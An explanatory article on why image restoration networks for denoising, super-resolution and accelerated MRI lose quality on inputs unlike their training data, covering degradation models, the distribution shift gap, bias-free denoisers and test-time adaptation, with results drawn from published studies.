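# Why image restoration networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how adapting them to a single test image is meant to help

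## What does a restoration network learn from its training data?

Image restoration recovers a clean image from a damaged or incomplete record of it. Examples include removing speckle from a photograph taken in poor light, enlarging a small picture without blurring it, and computing a medical scan from fewer measurements than a full scan takes. Neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values (parameters), now get the best scores on all of these tasks. They are trained on large collections of example images, and how well they restore a new image depends on how closely it resembles those examples. When it doesn't resemble them closely, quality can fall considerably. One proposed remedy is to continue training the network on the new image itself.

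### The degradation model

Researchers usually write the problem as

y = f(x) + noise

where x is the clean image and y is what the camera or scanner delivered. The operator f stands for everything systematic that happened to the picture on the way, such as blur or shrinking, and the noise is the random error on top. Operator and noise together make up the degradation model.

In denoising, f leaves the image unchanged, so the network only has to remove the noise. In super-resolution, f shrinks the image, often by a factor of four along each side, so each pixel of y corresponds to sixteen pixels of x.

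A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records points in the image's Fourier transform, which describes the picture as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, rather than pixels. Collecting all of these points is slow, and *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) reports that an examination often takes more than thirty minutes. Accelerated MRI skips some of the points, so f is a Fourier transform followed by a mask that discards most of the result. Modern scanners also record with several receiver coils at once, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest it, and f includes those sensitivities.

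None of these operations can be reversed directly. Infinitely many images would produce the same undersampled scan, and many sharp pictures shrink to the same thumbnail. Choosing among them requires a prior, which is an assumption about what clean images look like. A network learns its prior from examples, whereas in older methods researchers wrote it by hand, for instance as a preference for images that a few wavelets (small, localised wave patterns) can describe.

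### Making the pairs and fitting the network

Training requires pairs of a degraded image and its clean original. These pairs are rarely available, because a noisy snapshot doesn't come with a noise-free version. *Deep Internal Learning* (Tirer, Giryes and colleagues, 2023) describes the common practice of collecting clean images, choosing a degradation function f, and applying f to them to produce the degraded versions.

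For MRI, Zbontar and colleagues gathered 1,594 complete knee scans and imitated a faster scanner by deleting data. For a fourfold acceleration they kept the central 8% of the measured lines, which carry the coarse structure, and added randomly chosen lines until about a quarter of the total remained. The methods for degrading photographs are simpler still. *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* (Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues, 2026), a contest at a yearly workshop on image restoration, gave entrants 85,791 clean photographs from two collections. The entrants made the noisy versions by adding Gaussian random numbers with a standard deviation of 50 (pixel values run from 0 to 255). *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same two collections and shrank the images fourfold with bicubic interpolation, a standard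 resizing formula.

Fitting comes next. Write h for the network and θ for its parameters. A typical training objective, or loss, is the average squared error over the n pairs:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ‖x − h(y; θ)‖²

The parameters start out random. The training program runs a small batch of degraded images through the network, compares the outputs with the clean originals, and calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives for every parameter the direction in which the error would grow. It then moves each parameter slightly the other way:

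θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The step size η is the learning rate. In the denoising experiments of *VibrantLeaves* (2025), it fell from 0.0001 to 0.000001 during training. After many thousands of these steps, the parameters stay fixed and the network maps each new y to an output. Tirer and colleagues call this external learning because the network learned only from images other than the one it is restoring.

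A trainer can later resume training on different data, starting from the fitted parameters instead of random ones. This routine practice is called fine-tuning. The team that won the 2026 denoising contest first trained on a large collection of images, then fine-tuned on a smaller selection of high-quality ones.

Training minimizes the network's average error over these pairs, using a loss with no built-in knowledge of optics or anatomy. The trainer chooses the operator, the noise and the image collection used to make the pairs, and each choice affects what the network learns. *VibrantLeaves* shows the effect of the image collection by training the same denoising architectures on different sets of artificial images. After training on an older kind of artificial image, built from overlapping shapes, a network tended to reconstruct the complicated structures of real photographs out of small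 circles.

Evidence about the operator and noise comes from work on old cinema film. *AbsoluteDegradation* (Jastrzębski, Glinkowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two recipes for damaging clean video by training six restoration architectures on each. The new recipe imitates film closely, with grain whose strength varies with brightness, scratches that last for several frames, and the slight wobble of a film strip in its gate. Real archival footage has no clean original to compare with, so 93 people judged the results without knowing which recipe had been used. They preferred the networks trained on the new recipe in 64.7% of 1,395 trials, and did so for all six architectures. The margin is moderate, but it came from changing only the training data.

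### What can differ at test time

A mismatch between training and test data, or distribution shift, can enter at any of the places where the trainer made a choice.

The image content may differ. A hospital might run a network trained on knee scans on a patient's brain.

The operator that degraded a test image may differ from the one used in training. To enlarge a phone picture, a network has to undo whatever the phone did to the image, including blur from hand shake. Shocher, Cohen and Irani (2017), in *"Zero-Shot" Super-Resolution using Deep Internal Learning*, pointed out that lenses, sensors and hand movements vary from picture to picture, while the super-resolution networks of the time were trained on images shrunk with one fixed formula.

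The noise in a test image may differ from the noise in the training data. In MRI, a weaker magnet gives a noisier signal, and the scanners in use vary widely in strength. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026), the conventionally trained networks learn only from brain scans made on Siemens machines at New York University, but the test sets include machines from 0.3 to 7 tesla. For photographs, Paudel and colleagues note that real noise combines Gaussian noise, noise that depends on brightness, and JPEG compression artefacts, although their contest uses only Gaussian noise so that entries are easy to compare.

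In real photos, these differences mostly occur together. An old family photograph has film grain, faded colours, scratches and perhaps a style of dress and portraiture that is rare in modern photo collections. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing Old Photos Back to Life*, concluded that no degradation model could reproduce such damage realistically, and that networks trained on synthetic damage therefore did poorly on real damage. To find out which difference makes a network fail, researchers have to separate them. *Restoring Without Forgetting* (2026) does so by applying noise, motion blur, haze, rain and low light to the same set of clean photographs, so that only the degradation changes.

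Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a simple training recipe matters. Chen and colleagues write that networks trained on bicubic shrinking often cope well with more complicated degradations. But *RealRestorer* (2026) states that networks built for a single degradation tend to generalise poorly and may add new artefacts to images with unfamiliar damage. The NTIRE workshop's programme fits the second view better, since it includes a separate challenge on mobile real-world super-resolution (2026) for pictures with unknown degradations.

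### Two scores

Most of the evidence on these questions comes as one of two numbers. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the pixels of the output and those of the clean image:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary photograph; for MRI, Zbontar and colleagues use the largest value in the reference scan. The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the squared error always lowers the result by 10 · log₁₀(2), or about 3 dB, and a loss of 10 dB means ten times the squared error.

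The denoising contest used noise with a standard deviation of 50, so the noisy images had a mean squared error of 2,500, or about 14.2 dB. The winning entry scored 29.90 dB, which is a mean squared error of about 67, or a typical error of 8 grey levels per pixel value. Less than 0.03 dB separated the first four teams, a difference of under one per cent in mean squared error.

PSNR treats every pixel separately, so it is blind to whether the errors wreck an edge or scatter harmlessly over a lawn. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches instead. For a patch of the output and the matching patch of the clean image,

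SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂))

where μ and μ′ are the average brightnesses of the two patches, σ² and σ′² their variances, s the covariance between them, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the fraction stable. Zbontar and colleagues slide a window of 7 by 7 pixels across the image and combine the results. Identical images score 1.

PSNR measures how close a restored image's pixels are to the true ones, not how good the image looks. In the super-resolution contest of Chen and colleagues, one team ranked second for visual quality but twenty-fifth by PSNR, with 25.61 dB against the winner's 33.73 dB. Its pictures looked convincing, but their pixels were further from the true ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a holiday photo but could be dangerous for a medical scan.

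Computing either score also requires the clean image. A researcher who made the degraded version has it, but a radiologist with a fast scan or a family with a faded print does not.

### The distribution shift gap

If a network scores worse on unfamiliar data than on the kind it was trained on, the mismatch may not explain the whole difference, because some images are harder to restore than others.

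*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Zalbagi Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) tested restoration methods on knee scans that are hard to restore. To find them, the study restored 995 slices from the fastMRI collection with a network it did not otherwise use, and kept the 100 with the lowest SSIM. It then ran four other methods on these slices: two trained networks, a network fitted only to the scan itself, and a classical method with a hand-written prior. All four did worse on the hard slices by about the same amount. Training data can't easily explain this, because two of the methods had none. The hard slices appear to contain more fine detail, which the skipped measurements would have recorded.

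To separate the two effects, Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, defined the distribution shift gap. Call the training data P and the test data Q. Train one copy of the network on Q and another on P, and test both on Q:

gap = score(trained on Q, tested on Q) − score(trained on P, tested on Q)

Both terms use the same test images, so the difficulty of those images cancels, leaving the performance that suitable training data could have recovered.

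A U-Net, a widely used image-to-image architecture, reached an SSIM of 0.6865 on the hard knee slices after training on hard slices and 0.6861 after training on ordinary ones, a negligible gap of 0.0004. In the same study, a U-Net trained on knees and tested on brains reached 0.8521, against 0.9187 for one trained on brains, a gap of 0.0666. The raw scores are misleading here because the brain images scored far higher than the hard knee slices, yet the choice of training data mattered only for the brain images.

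Later MRI work, such as *D2SA* (2025), also compares networks trained on the source data with networks trained on the target data. Computing the gap requires enough clean images from Q to train a good network. With too few, the Q-trained network will be weak and the gap will look smaller than it is. Nobody can compute the gap for old photographs and archival film, because no clean originals survive.

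### Adjusting the network at test time

Test-time adaptation starts with a network already trained by external learning. Before producing the output, it takes further gradient steps on the degraded test image, using a self-supervised loss (one that needs no clean image). Zero-shot restoration starts from random parameters and trains on the test image alone, so it gains neither bias nor knowledge from an external collection.

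Both are forms of internal learning, the term Tirer and colleagues use for training on the input itself. The adaptive version uses the same gradient steps as ordinary fine-tuning, but far fewer of them and usually with a low learning rate. Tirer and colleagues explain that too much tuning on one image can overwrite the useful patterns the network learned from thousands of others. The steps also take time, and *TTTIR* (2026) points out that these methods need a separate adaptation stage for every test image or new kind of data.

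## Why does a network get worse when the test image differs from its training images?

Training on squared error steers a network toward the average of all the clean images that could lie behind an observation, with each candidate weighted by how probable it is given the observation and the training data. Statisticians call this the conditional mean. To see why it wins, take a single pixel whose possible clean values have the weighted average m. If the network outputs c, its expected squared error is

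(variance of the possible values) + (c − m)²

The network has no influence on the first term, so its best output is c = m.

### Where the weights come from

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, write out the conditional mean for a finite set of training images:

output(y) = Σ w(x) · x, with w(x) ∝ exp(−‖y − f(x)‖² / 2σ²)

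The sum runs over the training images x, the weights add up to 1, f is the operator and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The closer f(x) is to y, the more weight x gets. The smaller σ is, the more the weight is concentrated on the closest matches.

Suppose the observation is one pixel with the value 130, the operator does nothing, and the training set contains only the values 100 and 150. With an assumed noise level of σ = 10, the formula gives 146, because 150 is a much better match than 100. With σ = 50, both values are plausible and the formula gives 126. If σ is 10 again and the training set also includes 135, the formula gives 137. The estimate changes with the assumed noise and the training examples, even though the observation is always 130.

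A mismatch therefore has an exact cost. Write m_P(y) for the conditional mean under the training data P and m_Q(y) for the one under the test data Q. A network that has learned m_P perfectly makes this much more error on the test data than one that has learned m_Q:

extra error = average over test inputs of ‖m_P(y) − m_Q(y)‖²

This is the distribution shift gap for ideal networks, measured in squared error instead of SSIM.

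Real networks don't compute that sum, which can only return blends of whole training images. A convolutional network calculates each output pixel from a limited window of the input and applies the same rule at every position. When Nguyen and colleagues built these two restrictions into the formula, it averaged pixels from matching training patches, so the output became a patchwork. They compared this formula with trained networks of three designs, mostly on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The outputs agreed to about 25 dB or better, typically differing by no more than about 14 grey levels out of 255. This rough match held for denoising, filling in missing regions, deblurring and fourfold accelerated MRI.

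The formula also held to some extent on unfamiliar images. For a network trained on faces and tested on small photographs of animals and vehicles, it predicted the output closely at high noise but less well at low noise. Such a network restores a car using patches of faces, which works better than might be expected because a small patch of cheek can look much like a small patch of car door.

### A worked example

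Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues work through a case simple enough to solve by hand. The clean signal is a list of n numbers, made by adding together d fixed patterns, each scaled by a random strength of variance 1. The observation is this signal with noise of variance s² added to every number. The estimator first projects the observation onto the patterns, which removes the part of the noise that no mixture of the patterns could produce. It then multiplies the result by a number a between 0 and 1.

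For one pattern with strength c, the projected observation is c + z, where z is noise, and the estimate is a(c + z). The expected squared error is

(1 − a)² + a²s²

The first term is signal lost by shrinking too much and the second is noise left in by shrinking too little. Completing the square turns the same expression into

(1 + s²)(a − 1/(1 + s²))² + s²/(1 + s²)

so the best choice is a = 1/(1 + s²). The last term is the error that remains even then, and the first is the excess from a wrong a. It agrees with the general rule above: the two estimates differ by (a − best a) times the observation, and the observation has variance 1 + s².

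An estimator trained at noise variance 0.1 uses a = 1/1.1 = 0.909, but the best value for test data with noise variance 1.0 is 0.5. The excess error is 2 × (0.909 − 0.5)² = 0.335, which raises the error per dimension from 0.5 to 0.835, a loss of about 2.2 dB. The estimator still has the right patterns, but it gives the observation too much weight and leaves noise in the output.

The opposite mistake is worse in relative terms. An estimator trained at a noise variance of 1.0 and tested at 0.1 has an error of 0.275, when 0.091 was possible, a loss of 4.8 dB. It shrinks away signal that was clear in the observation.

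Both drops in performance come from a single wrong number, which makes them good candidates for test-time adaptation, and the same paper gives a loss function, computed from y alone, for finding the right a. A change in the images is harder to repair. Suppose the noise variance stays at 0.1, but the test signals use partly different patterns, so that a fifth of their energy falls outside the patterns learned in training. The error rises from 0.091 to 0.289, about 5 dB, and even the best a for the new signals leaves it at 0.289 to three decimals. To undo this increase, adaptation would have to change the patterns themselves, but a single noisy mixture of d patterns contains far too little information to identify them all.

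### What a change of images costs

Information theory puts a total on that second kind of loss. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026) derives an identity first found by Verdú. With Q for the test images and P for the training images, it reads

D(Q‖P) = ½ ∫ [error of the P denoiser − error of the Q denoiser] dρ

Both errors are squared errors on the test images, and ρ is one divided by the noise variance, running from zero to infinity. The left side is the relative entropy, which is the average, over test images, of the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under Q than under P. So the rarer the test images are in the training distribution, the more error an ideal denoiser must make somewhere along the range of noise levels. The identity covers pure denoising by perfect conditional means, and it doesn't determine at which noise level the error will occur.

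When measurements are missing, a wrong prior can cost more. Ma, Baron and Beirami (2015), in *Mismatched Estimation in Large Linear Systems*, studied signals measured through random matrices with fewer measurements than unknowns. Each unknown then behaves like a separate noisy reading, whose noise variance is

measurement noise + (average error of the estimates) / δ

where δ is the number of measurements per unknown. With δ = 0.2, every unit of error adds five units of noise. A wrong prior raises the error, the larger error raises the effective noise, and the extra noise raises the error again. In one of their examples the measurement noise was only 0.03, but the effective noise was 0.27 with the correct prior and about 0.31 with a prior that expected twice as many nonzero values. The derivation uses a technique from physics that lacks a full proof, and an MRI mask isn't a random matrix,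 so the result suggests the direction of the effect for MRI and not its size.

*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) isolated the effect of the prior in computed tomography (CT), which builds an image from X-ray projections. It reconstructed small images from only 20 viewing angles and compared a learned prior with total variation, a hand-written prior that penalises brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. The learned prior, trained on handwritten digits, beat total variation on digits but lost to it on pictures of clothing. It won again when only the denoiser's parameters were replaced with ones trained on clothing. Three separately trained denoisers gave the same direction for every effect and differed by at most 0.3 dB, about a tenth of the size of the effects. Transfer from digits to clothing also differed from transfer in the other direction, much as the relative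 entropies D(Q‖P) and D(P‖Q) are generally unequal. However, the test used only simple toy images and compared the learned prior only with total variation.

### Noise stronger than any in training

Practical denoisers can use different values of a. Researchers usually train them on a range of noise levels, and the network adjusts its smoothing to each image. Its performance starts to get worse when the noise level falls outside that range.

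Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, traced the failure to one ingredient. Most networks pass their values through rectifiers, which set negative numbers to zero. For any given input, such a network computes

f(y) = A·y + b

where the matrix A and the vector b both depend on y. The vector b comes from the constants, called biases, that each layer adds to its results. Mohan and colleagues trained a standard denoiser on noise up to σ = 30, 55 or 100 and measured b. Inside the training range it was small, and A did nearly all the work. Beyond the range b grew explosively, and the network removed much less noise than the image contained.

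They then removed every additive constant from the networks and retrained them. One such "bias-free" network, trained only on noise up to σ = 10, denoised an image at σ = 90 about as well as the best methods of the time, while the ordinary version failed badly. They found the same difference in all four architectures they tried.

Removing the biases, the constants added in each layer, helps because the network's output then scales with its input. Multiplying the input of a rectifier by a positive number k multiplies its output by k, and the same is true of a layer without biases, so the whole network satisfies f(ky) = k·f(y). Dividing an image with noise of σ = 90 by 9 gives a fainter image with noise of σ = 10, which is inside the training range, and the output for the original is exactly nine times the output for the faint version. The network does have to handle faint images, but as Mohan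 and colleagues put it, "a rescaled image is still an image". They add that their observations show the biases were preventing generalisation, but don't fully explain why the networks generalise so well without them.

Their analysis also gives an estimate of how much error should grow with noise. As the noise level σ rises, the number of image features a bias-free network keeps falls roughly in proportion to 1/σ. The squared error is about σ² times the number of features kept, so it grows roughly in proportion to σ. Going from σ = 60 to σ = 100 should therefore lower PSNR by about 2.2 dB.

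Recent networks lose far more than that. *Learning to Restore More* (2026) tested four restoration models, trained at σ = 15, 25 and 50, on a standard set of 68 photographs. Their scores fell by about 6.5 dB, from between 27.1 and 27.3 dB at σ = 60, just past the training range, to between 20.6 and 20.7 dB at σ = 100.

Removing biases from a modern network is possible but fragile. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, trained a bias-free network with 0.82 million parameters on noise up to about σ = 64. It scored 28.9 dB at σ = 65, 22.8 dB at 150 and 20.0 dB at 200, where the noisy input scored 7.4 dB. Performance did not collapse suddenly, but the 6.1 dB drop from 65 to 150 exceeds the yardstick's 3.6 dB. Some of the difference may come from Markou's clipping of pixel values at black and white, which changes the character of very strong noise. Markou trained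 no version with biases, so the experiment can't show how much removing them contributed. It does show that a single layer normalization, which rescales values by their own spread and is the default in the design Markou started from, is enough to destroy the property.

*Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem with any architecture. The method subtracts the noisy image's mean and divides by its standard deviation, runs the network, and then reverses both steps. Changes in overall brightness and contrast therefore don't affect the network's input. Unfamiliar noise can still cause errors, but only by changing how the normalized image looks.

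These remedies are applied before deployment and need no gradient steps on the test image, so adaptation is most useful here for networks already trained with biases. Neither the scaling property nor adapting a single scale covers every change in degradation. When Mohan and colleagues degraded images with blur as well as noise, removing the biases helped with unseen noise levels but not with unseen amounts of blur.

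### Learning the noise instead of the image

A denoiser can do well in training by learning what images look like, or by learning what the noise looks like and subtracting it. Only the first approach carries over to test images with a new kind of noise.

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Image Training for Generalizable Deep Image Denoising*, argued that networks mostly learn to detect noise and learn little about image content. They trained SwinIR, a widely used restoration network, only on microscope images of stained tissue with Gaussian noise added, and found that it could also remove the same noise from ordinary photographs.

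Alternatively, if a network works by matching small patches, as the patchwork theory holds, tissue and photographs may share enough of them to explain the result. Under either explanation, changing the content matters little in denoising as long as the noise stays the same. The tissue experiment alone can't show which explanation is right.

The tests on unfamiliar noise are stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues trained several networks on Gaussian noise with σ = 15 and tested them on simulated camera noise. DnCNN, an older and simpler network, had a PSNR of 29.44 dB, while the newer Restormer reached only 19.31 dB. Better performance on the training noise evidently doesn't guarantee better performance on other noise. To address this, they hid most of the input pixels during training, usually 75% to 85%, so that the network had to rebuild image content. This raised the PSNR on grainy computer-rendered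 images from 25.91 to 28.25 dB. On the camera noise, it only matched DnCNN's PSNR, and hiding pixels loses some fine detail.

Hu, You and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models*, tested what makes a network take one route or the other. They chose rain removal because a rainy picture is a clean background plus bright streaks, so they could score the two parts separately. They trained networks on between 8 and 30,000 background patches with the same simulated rain, then tested them on rain from a different simulator. Networks trained on eight patches removed the new rain, while those trained on 256 or more left it almost untouched.

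They suggest that a network fits whichever is simpler, the background or the rain. A few backgrounds are easier to learn than the rain, but thousands of varied ones are harder. If so, a network trained on more complicated rain should be able to train on more backgrounds before it stops generalising, and it did. The network failed to generalise at 16 background patches with the simplest rain, but only above 512 with the most varied rain. Every version failed at 30,000 patches, so more varied rain raised the limit but did not remove it.

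Hu and colleagues trained a small network to recover a cosine curve from noisy points. The noise had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, but mean 10 and standard deviation 5 in testing. After training on a slow cosine, the network's mean squared error was 0.35. After training on a curve that oscillated eight times as fast, the error was 49.8, and the output followed the shifted points. But the network trained on the slow cosine returned that curve even when the true curve was a fast one. The conditional mean should give the same result, since every training example was the slow cosine.

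The same trade-off appeared in the rain experiments, but PSNR only partly reflected it, because a network that changes nothing keeps the background intact and can score well with the rain still in place. Cutting the training backgrounds from 30,000 to 64 made one network remove far more of the new rain, but its background error more than doubled and its PSNR fell from 25.15 to 20.87 dB. A middle setting, with 512 backgrounds and more varied rain, did better, improving RCDNet, a network designed for rain removal, from 28.54 to 29.60 dB.

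Hu and colleagues also tested a network that already had knowledge of images. They took a generative model pretrained on a large collection of photographs, froze the part that produces images, and trained only the part that reads the degraded input. When trained on Gaussian blur and tested on motion blur, the model scored 29.48 dB, about 1 dB above ordinary networks. Without pretraining, the same architecture failed on unfamiliar rain just as the ordinary networks did, so the gain came from the pretraining rather than the architecture.

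Adaptation could plausibly help with unfamiliar noise, because one photograph contains the noise at thousands of positions, enough to estimate its statistics. *Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching* (2025) uses these statistics without changing the network. It converts unfamiliar noise into approximately Gaussian noise, which an existing denoiser can then remove. Both approaches have difficulty telling noise from fine texture when no clean image is available.

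### Crops and whole images

A network can also do worse on a test image whose content, blur and noise all match the training data, because the test image is larger than the images it trained on. Graphics cards have limited memory, so researchers usually train on small crops and run the network on whole images.

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Image Restoration by Revisiting Global Information Aggregation* that the difference between training crops and full test images matters for networks that summarise the entire input. One common component averages each internal feature over the whole picture and uses the averages to strengthen or weaken the features. In GoPro, a standard collection of blurred street scenes, a training crop of 256 by 256 pixels covers 7% of a full frame of 720 by 1,280. A crop might show only sky or only a wall, while a full frame mixes many parts of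 the scene. Chu and colleagues plotted the averages and found that their distribution was clearly different for full test images than for training crops.

Cutting the test image into tiles recreates the training conditions but leaves visible seams. Training on full frames avoids both the mismatch and the seams, but a 32-gigabyte graphics card could only fit 384 by 384 crops when training Restormer. Chu and colleagues instead replaced each whole-image average at test time with an average over a window around each pixel, no smaller than the training crop. This improved three deblurring networks by 0.37, 0.65 and 0.65 dB on GoPro, with almost no extra computation and no changes to their parameters.

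The distribution shift gap largely leaves out this loss. If both networks it compares were trained on crops, both do worse on full images, and most of the effect cancels. The loss can also distort tests of adaptation. If gradient steps on a full test image correct some of these averages, an experimenter may credit the steps with overcoming a shift in the data, when changing how the network averages would have given the same improvement without them.

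## How much quality do restoration networks lose?

Few experiments measure the distribution shift gap directly. More often, researchers report how far one network's score falls between a familiar test set and an unfamiliar one, and some of that drop may occur because the unfamiliar images are harder to restore.

### Super-resolution with unfamiliar blur

In 2017, Shocher and colleagues tested EDSR+, the leading super-resolution network of the time, on BSD100, a standard set of 100 photographs. It scored 32.37 dB on copies shrunk to half size with bicubic interpolation, the method used in its training. When they instead blurred each photograph before shrinking it, using a Gaussian kernel (the pattern over which a blur spreads each pixel) of random shape and direction, EDSR+ scored 27.78 dB, which means almost three times the squared error. Its lead over VDSR, an older network, fell from 0.47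 dB to 0.06 dB.

The 4.6 dB drop overstates how much EDSR+ loses to unfamiliar blur, because the blurred copies are also harder to restore. A wide blur erases fine detail before the image is shrunk, and even a network trained on random blurs would lose some of that detail. Shocher and colleagues trained no such network, but their zero-shot method, ZSSR, offers a rough substitute because it uses no outside training data that could differ from the test image. ZSSR scored 31.65 dB on the bicubic copies, and 29.68 dB on the blurred ones when the researchers supplied the true kernel of each. If that 2.0 dB loss reflects the added difficulty, about 2.6 dB of EDSR+'s drop comes from the mismatch with its training data.

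Nobody knows the true kernel of a photo downloaded from the internet. ZSSR scored 28.81 dB with kernels estimated from the images, 1.0 dB above EDSR+. A 2013 method that uses no deep learning also beat EDSR+, with 28.42 dB. A network trained on random blurs would have to infer the blur from the image too, so it would probably beat EDSR+ by between 1.0 and 2.6 dB.

In another test, Shocher and colleagues damaged each shrunken photograph with Gaussian noise, speckle noise or JPEG compression, chosen at random. EDSR+ scored 27.56 dB, below the 27.92 dB of bicubic interpolation, which requires no training. EDSR+ had trained only on clean shrunken photographs, and presumably sharpened the noise and compression blocks as if they were detail. ZSSR reached 28.61 dB without being given the type of damage. All three methods restored the same images, so image difficulty can't explain the 1.05 dB gap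 between EDSR+ and ZSSR, or the other differences in score.

### Denoisers and real cameras

In *TTT-MIM*, Mansour, Zhong and colleagues measured how much quality a denoiser loses by training on artificial noise. They trained a U-Net on 38,400 photographs with Gaussian noise at a fixed standard deviation of about 18 grey levels. It scored 28.98 dB on SIDD, a collection of phone photographs with real noise. A copy fine-tuned on such photographs and their clean versions scored 37.78 dB.

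The 8.8 dB gap means the original network left 7.6 times as much squared error as the fine-tuned copy. The noisy photographs scored 25.49 dB, so the original network removed a little over half of their squared error and the fine-tuned copy removed about 94%. Mansour and colleagues attribute the gap to the nature of camera noise, which changes substantially as the camera processes the picture.

This is close to a true gap, since both networks restored the same images. The test used only ten images because some of the compared methods were very slow. On 4,000 SIDD images the scores were 31.60 and 42.31 dB, a gap of 10.7 dB. Mansour and colleagues also found that when there is plenty of target data, training on it from the start works better than fine-tuning, so their figures may understate the gap for the larger collections.

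Real noise doesn't always reduce quality this much. On PolyU, another set of camera photographs, the same U-Net trailed its fine-tuned copy by only 1.3 dB, and on microscope images by 1.4 dB. The noise in both sets is weak, with noisy inputs already at 36.7 and 39.1 dB, so there is less quality to lose. Artificial noise of unfamiliar strength can cause a larger loss. With Gaussian noise of four times the training variance, the gap was 7.8 dB.

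The U-Net also lost quality when the noise stayed the same and only the type of image changed. It trailed the fine-tuned copy by 4.7 dB on MRI images and 7.7 dB on CT images. On CT, it raised the images from 36.86 to 43.73 dB, while the fine-tuned copy reached 51.45 dB. This qualifies the earlier finding by Chen, Gu and colleagues that a denoiser trained on microscope images of tissue could also clean ordinary photographs, because a denoiser can work on new content and still fall far short of the best achievable result. CT images contain large smooth regions, so a network trained on them can probably remove as noise much of what a network trained on photographs has to treat as possible texture.

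Concern about synthetic noise goes back at least to *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms With Real Photographs* (Plotz and Roth, 2017). Plotz and Roth photographed each scene at a low light sensitivity (ISO) to get a nearly clean reference, and again at a high one to get a noisy picture. They then corrected the pairs for small shifts in position and brightness. Their Darmstadt Noise Dataset (DND) contains 50 scenes from four cameras, ranging from a full-frame Sony to a Nexus phone. On these photographs, BM3D, a method from before deep learning that filters similar image patches together, clearly beat several newer methods, including learned ones, that had done well on synthetic noise.

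That ranking reflected the training data of the time. *A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras*, which introduced SIDD, reports that networks performed better when trained on its pairs of real noisy and clean images than on substitutes, such as low-ISO photographs treated as clean. The U-Net of Mansour and colleagues likewise improved on DND, from 35.08 dB after training on Gaussian noise to 38.77 dB after fine-tuning on SIDD, whose images resemble those in DND.

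Training on synthetic damage has improved as well. In *UniRestorer++*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 2.9 billion parameters only on a very wide range of synthetic damage, including several kinds of noise, blur, compression, rain and haze. It scored 38.72 dB on SIDD, against 40.30 dB for NAFNet, a denoiser trained on SIDD. A baseline of 238 million parameters trained on the same synthetic damage scored 23.94 dB, so the wide range of damage wasn't enough by itself.

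### MRI

The cleanest measurements come from MRI. In 2022, Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues calculated the full gap for the change from knees to brains and for three other changes. They used 100 test slices for each change and tested two architectures, the U-Net and the stronger VarNet, which repeatedly corrects its output against the scanner measurements. The table gives the results in SSIM.

| Training scans | Test scans | U-Net trained on old kind | U-Net trained on new kind | U-Net gap | VarNet gap |
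|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees | Brains | 0.852 | 0.919 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Knees, New York University | Knees, Stanford | 0.683 | 0.716 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| Brains, T2 contrast | Brains, T1 contrast | 0.851 | 0.903 | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| Knees, fourfold acceleration | Knees, twofold acceleration | 0.839 | 0.900 | 0.062 | 0.048 |

All of these gaps are far larger than the 0.0004 for the knee slices that were merely hard to restore.

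An SSIM difference of 0.067 is easier to judge relative to how far each score falls short of a perfect 1. On brain scans, the U-Net trained on brains fell short by 0.081 and the one trained on knees by 0.148, which is 82% more. The shortfall grew by 62% when the acceleration changed and by 53% when the contrast changed, but by only 12% when the hospital changed. Stanford's scans are hard for both networks. Their slices are 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm, which weakens the signal, so even the network trained on them did poorly.

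The network lost quality on the twofold scans even though they contain twice as many measurements as fourfold scans and should be easier to reconstruct. It had learned to correct the errors caused by one pattern of missing lines, and the twofold scans had a different pattern.

The training sets in these experiments had only 300 to 400 slices, but Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues found that training on more slices raised SSIM by less than half a per cent.

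In 2021, Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues had asked whether older methods would be safer. Besides the hard knee slices, they tried the same four methods on new kinds of scan. These were the U-Net, VarNet, the classical method and ConvDecoder, the network fitted only to the scan itself. Even the last two have settings that someone must choose, such as the weight the classical method gives to its prior. The researchers chose these settings on one collection of scans and applied the methods to another. When they moved from knee scans made in New York to ones made at Stanford, or between knees and brains, all four methods lost similar amounts of quality. The best method before a change was typically still the best after it.

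The knee and brain drops are true gaps, even for methods with only a few settings to tune, because the study scored the same images after preparing each method on one anatomy and then on the other. The Stanford comparison used different test images, and part of that drop must come from their thinner, noisier slices.

The similar averages can mislead for two reasons. First, VarNet initially did especially badly on the Stanford scans because their resolution was different, and the researchers adjusted the resolution by hand before comparing VarNet with the other methods. A hospital that ran the network without this adjustment would see a larger drop. Second, some brain images reconstructed by networks trained on knees kept visible aliasing, which is false repeated structure caused by the skipped measurements. ConvDecoder was more stable in the example shown, and the classical method produced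 such artefacts whether or not the anatomy had changed.

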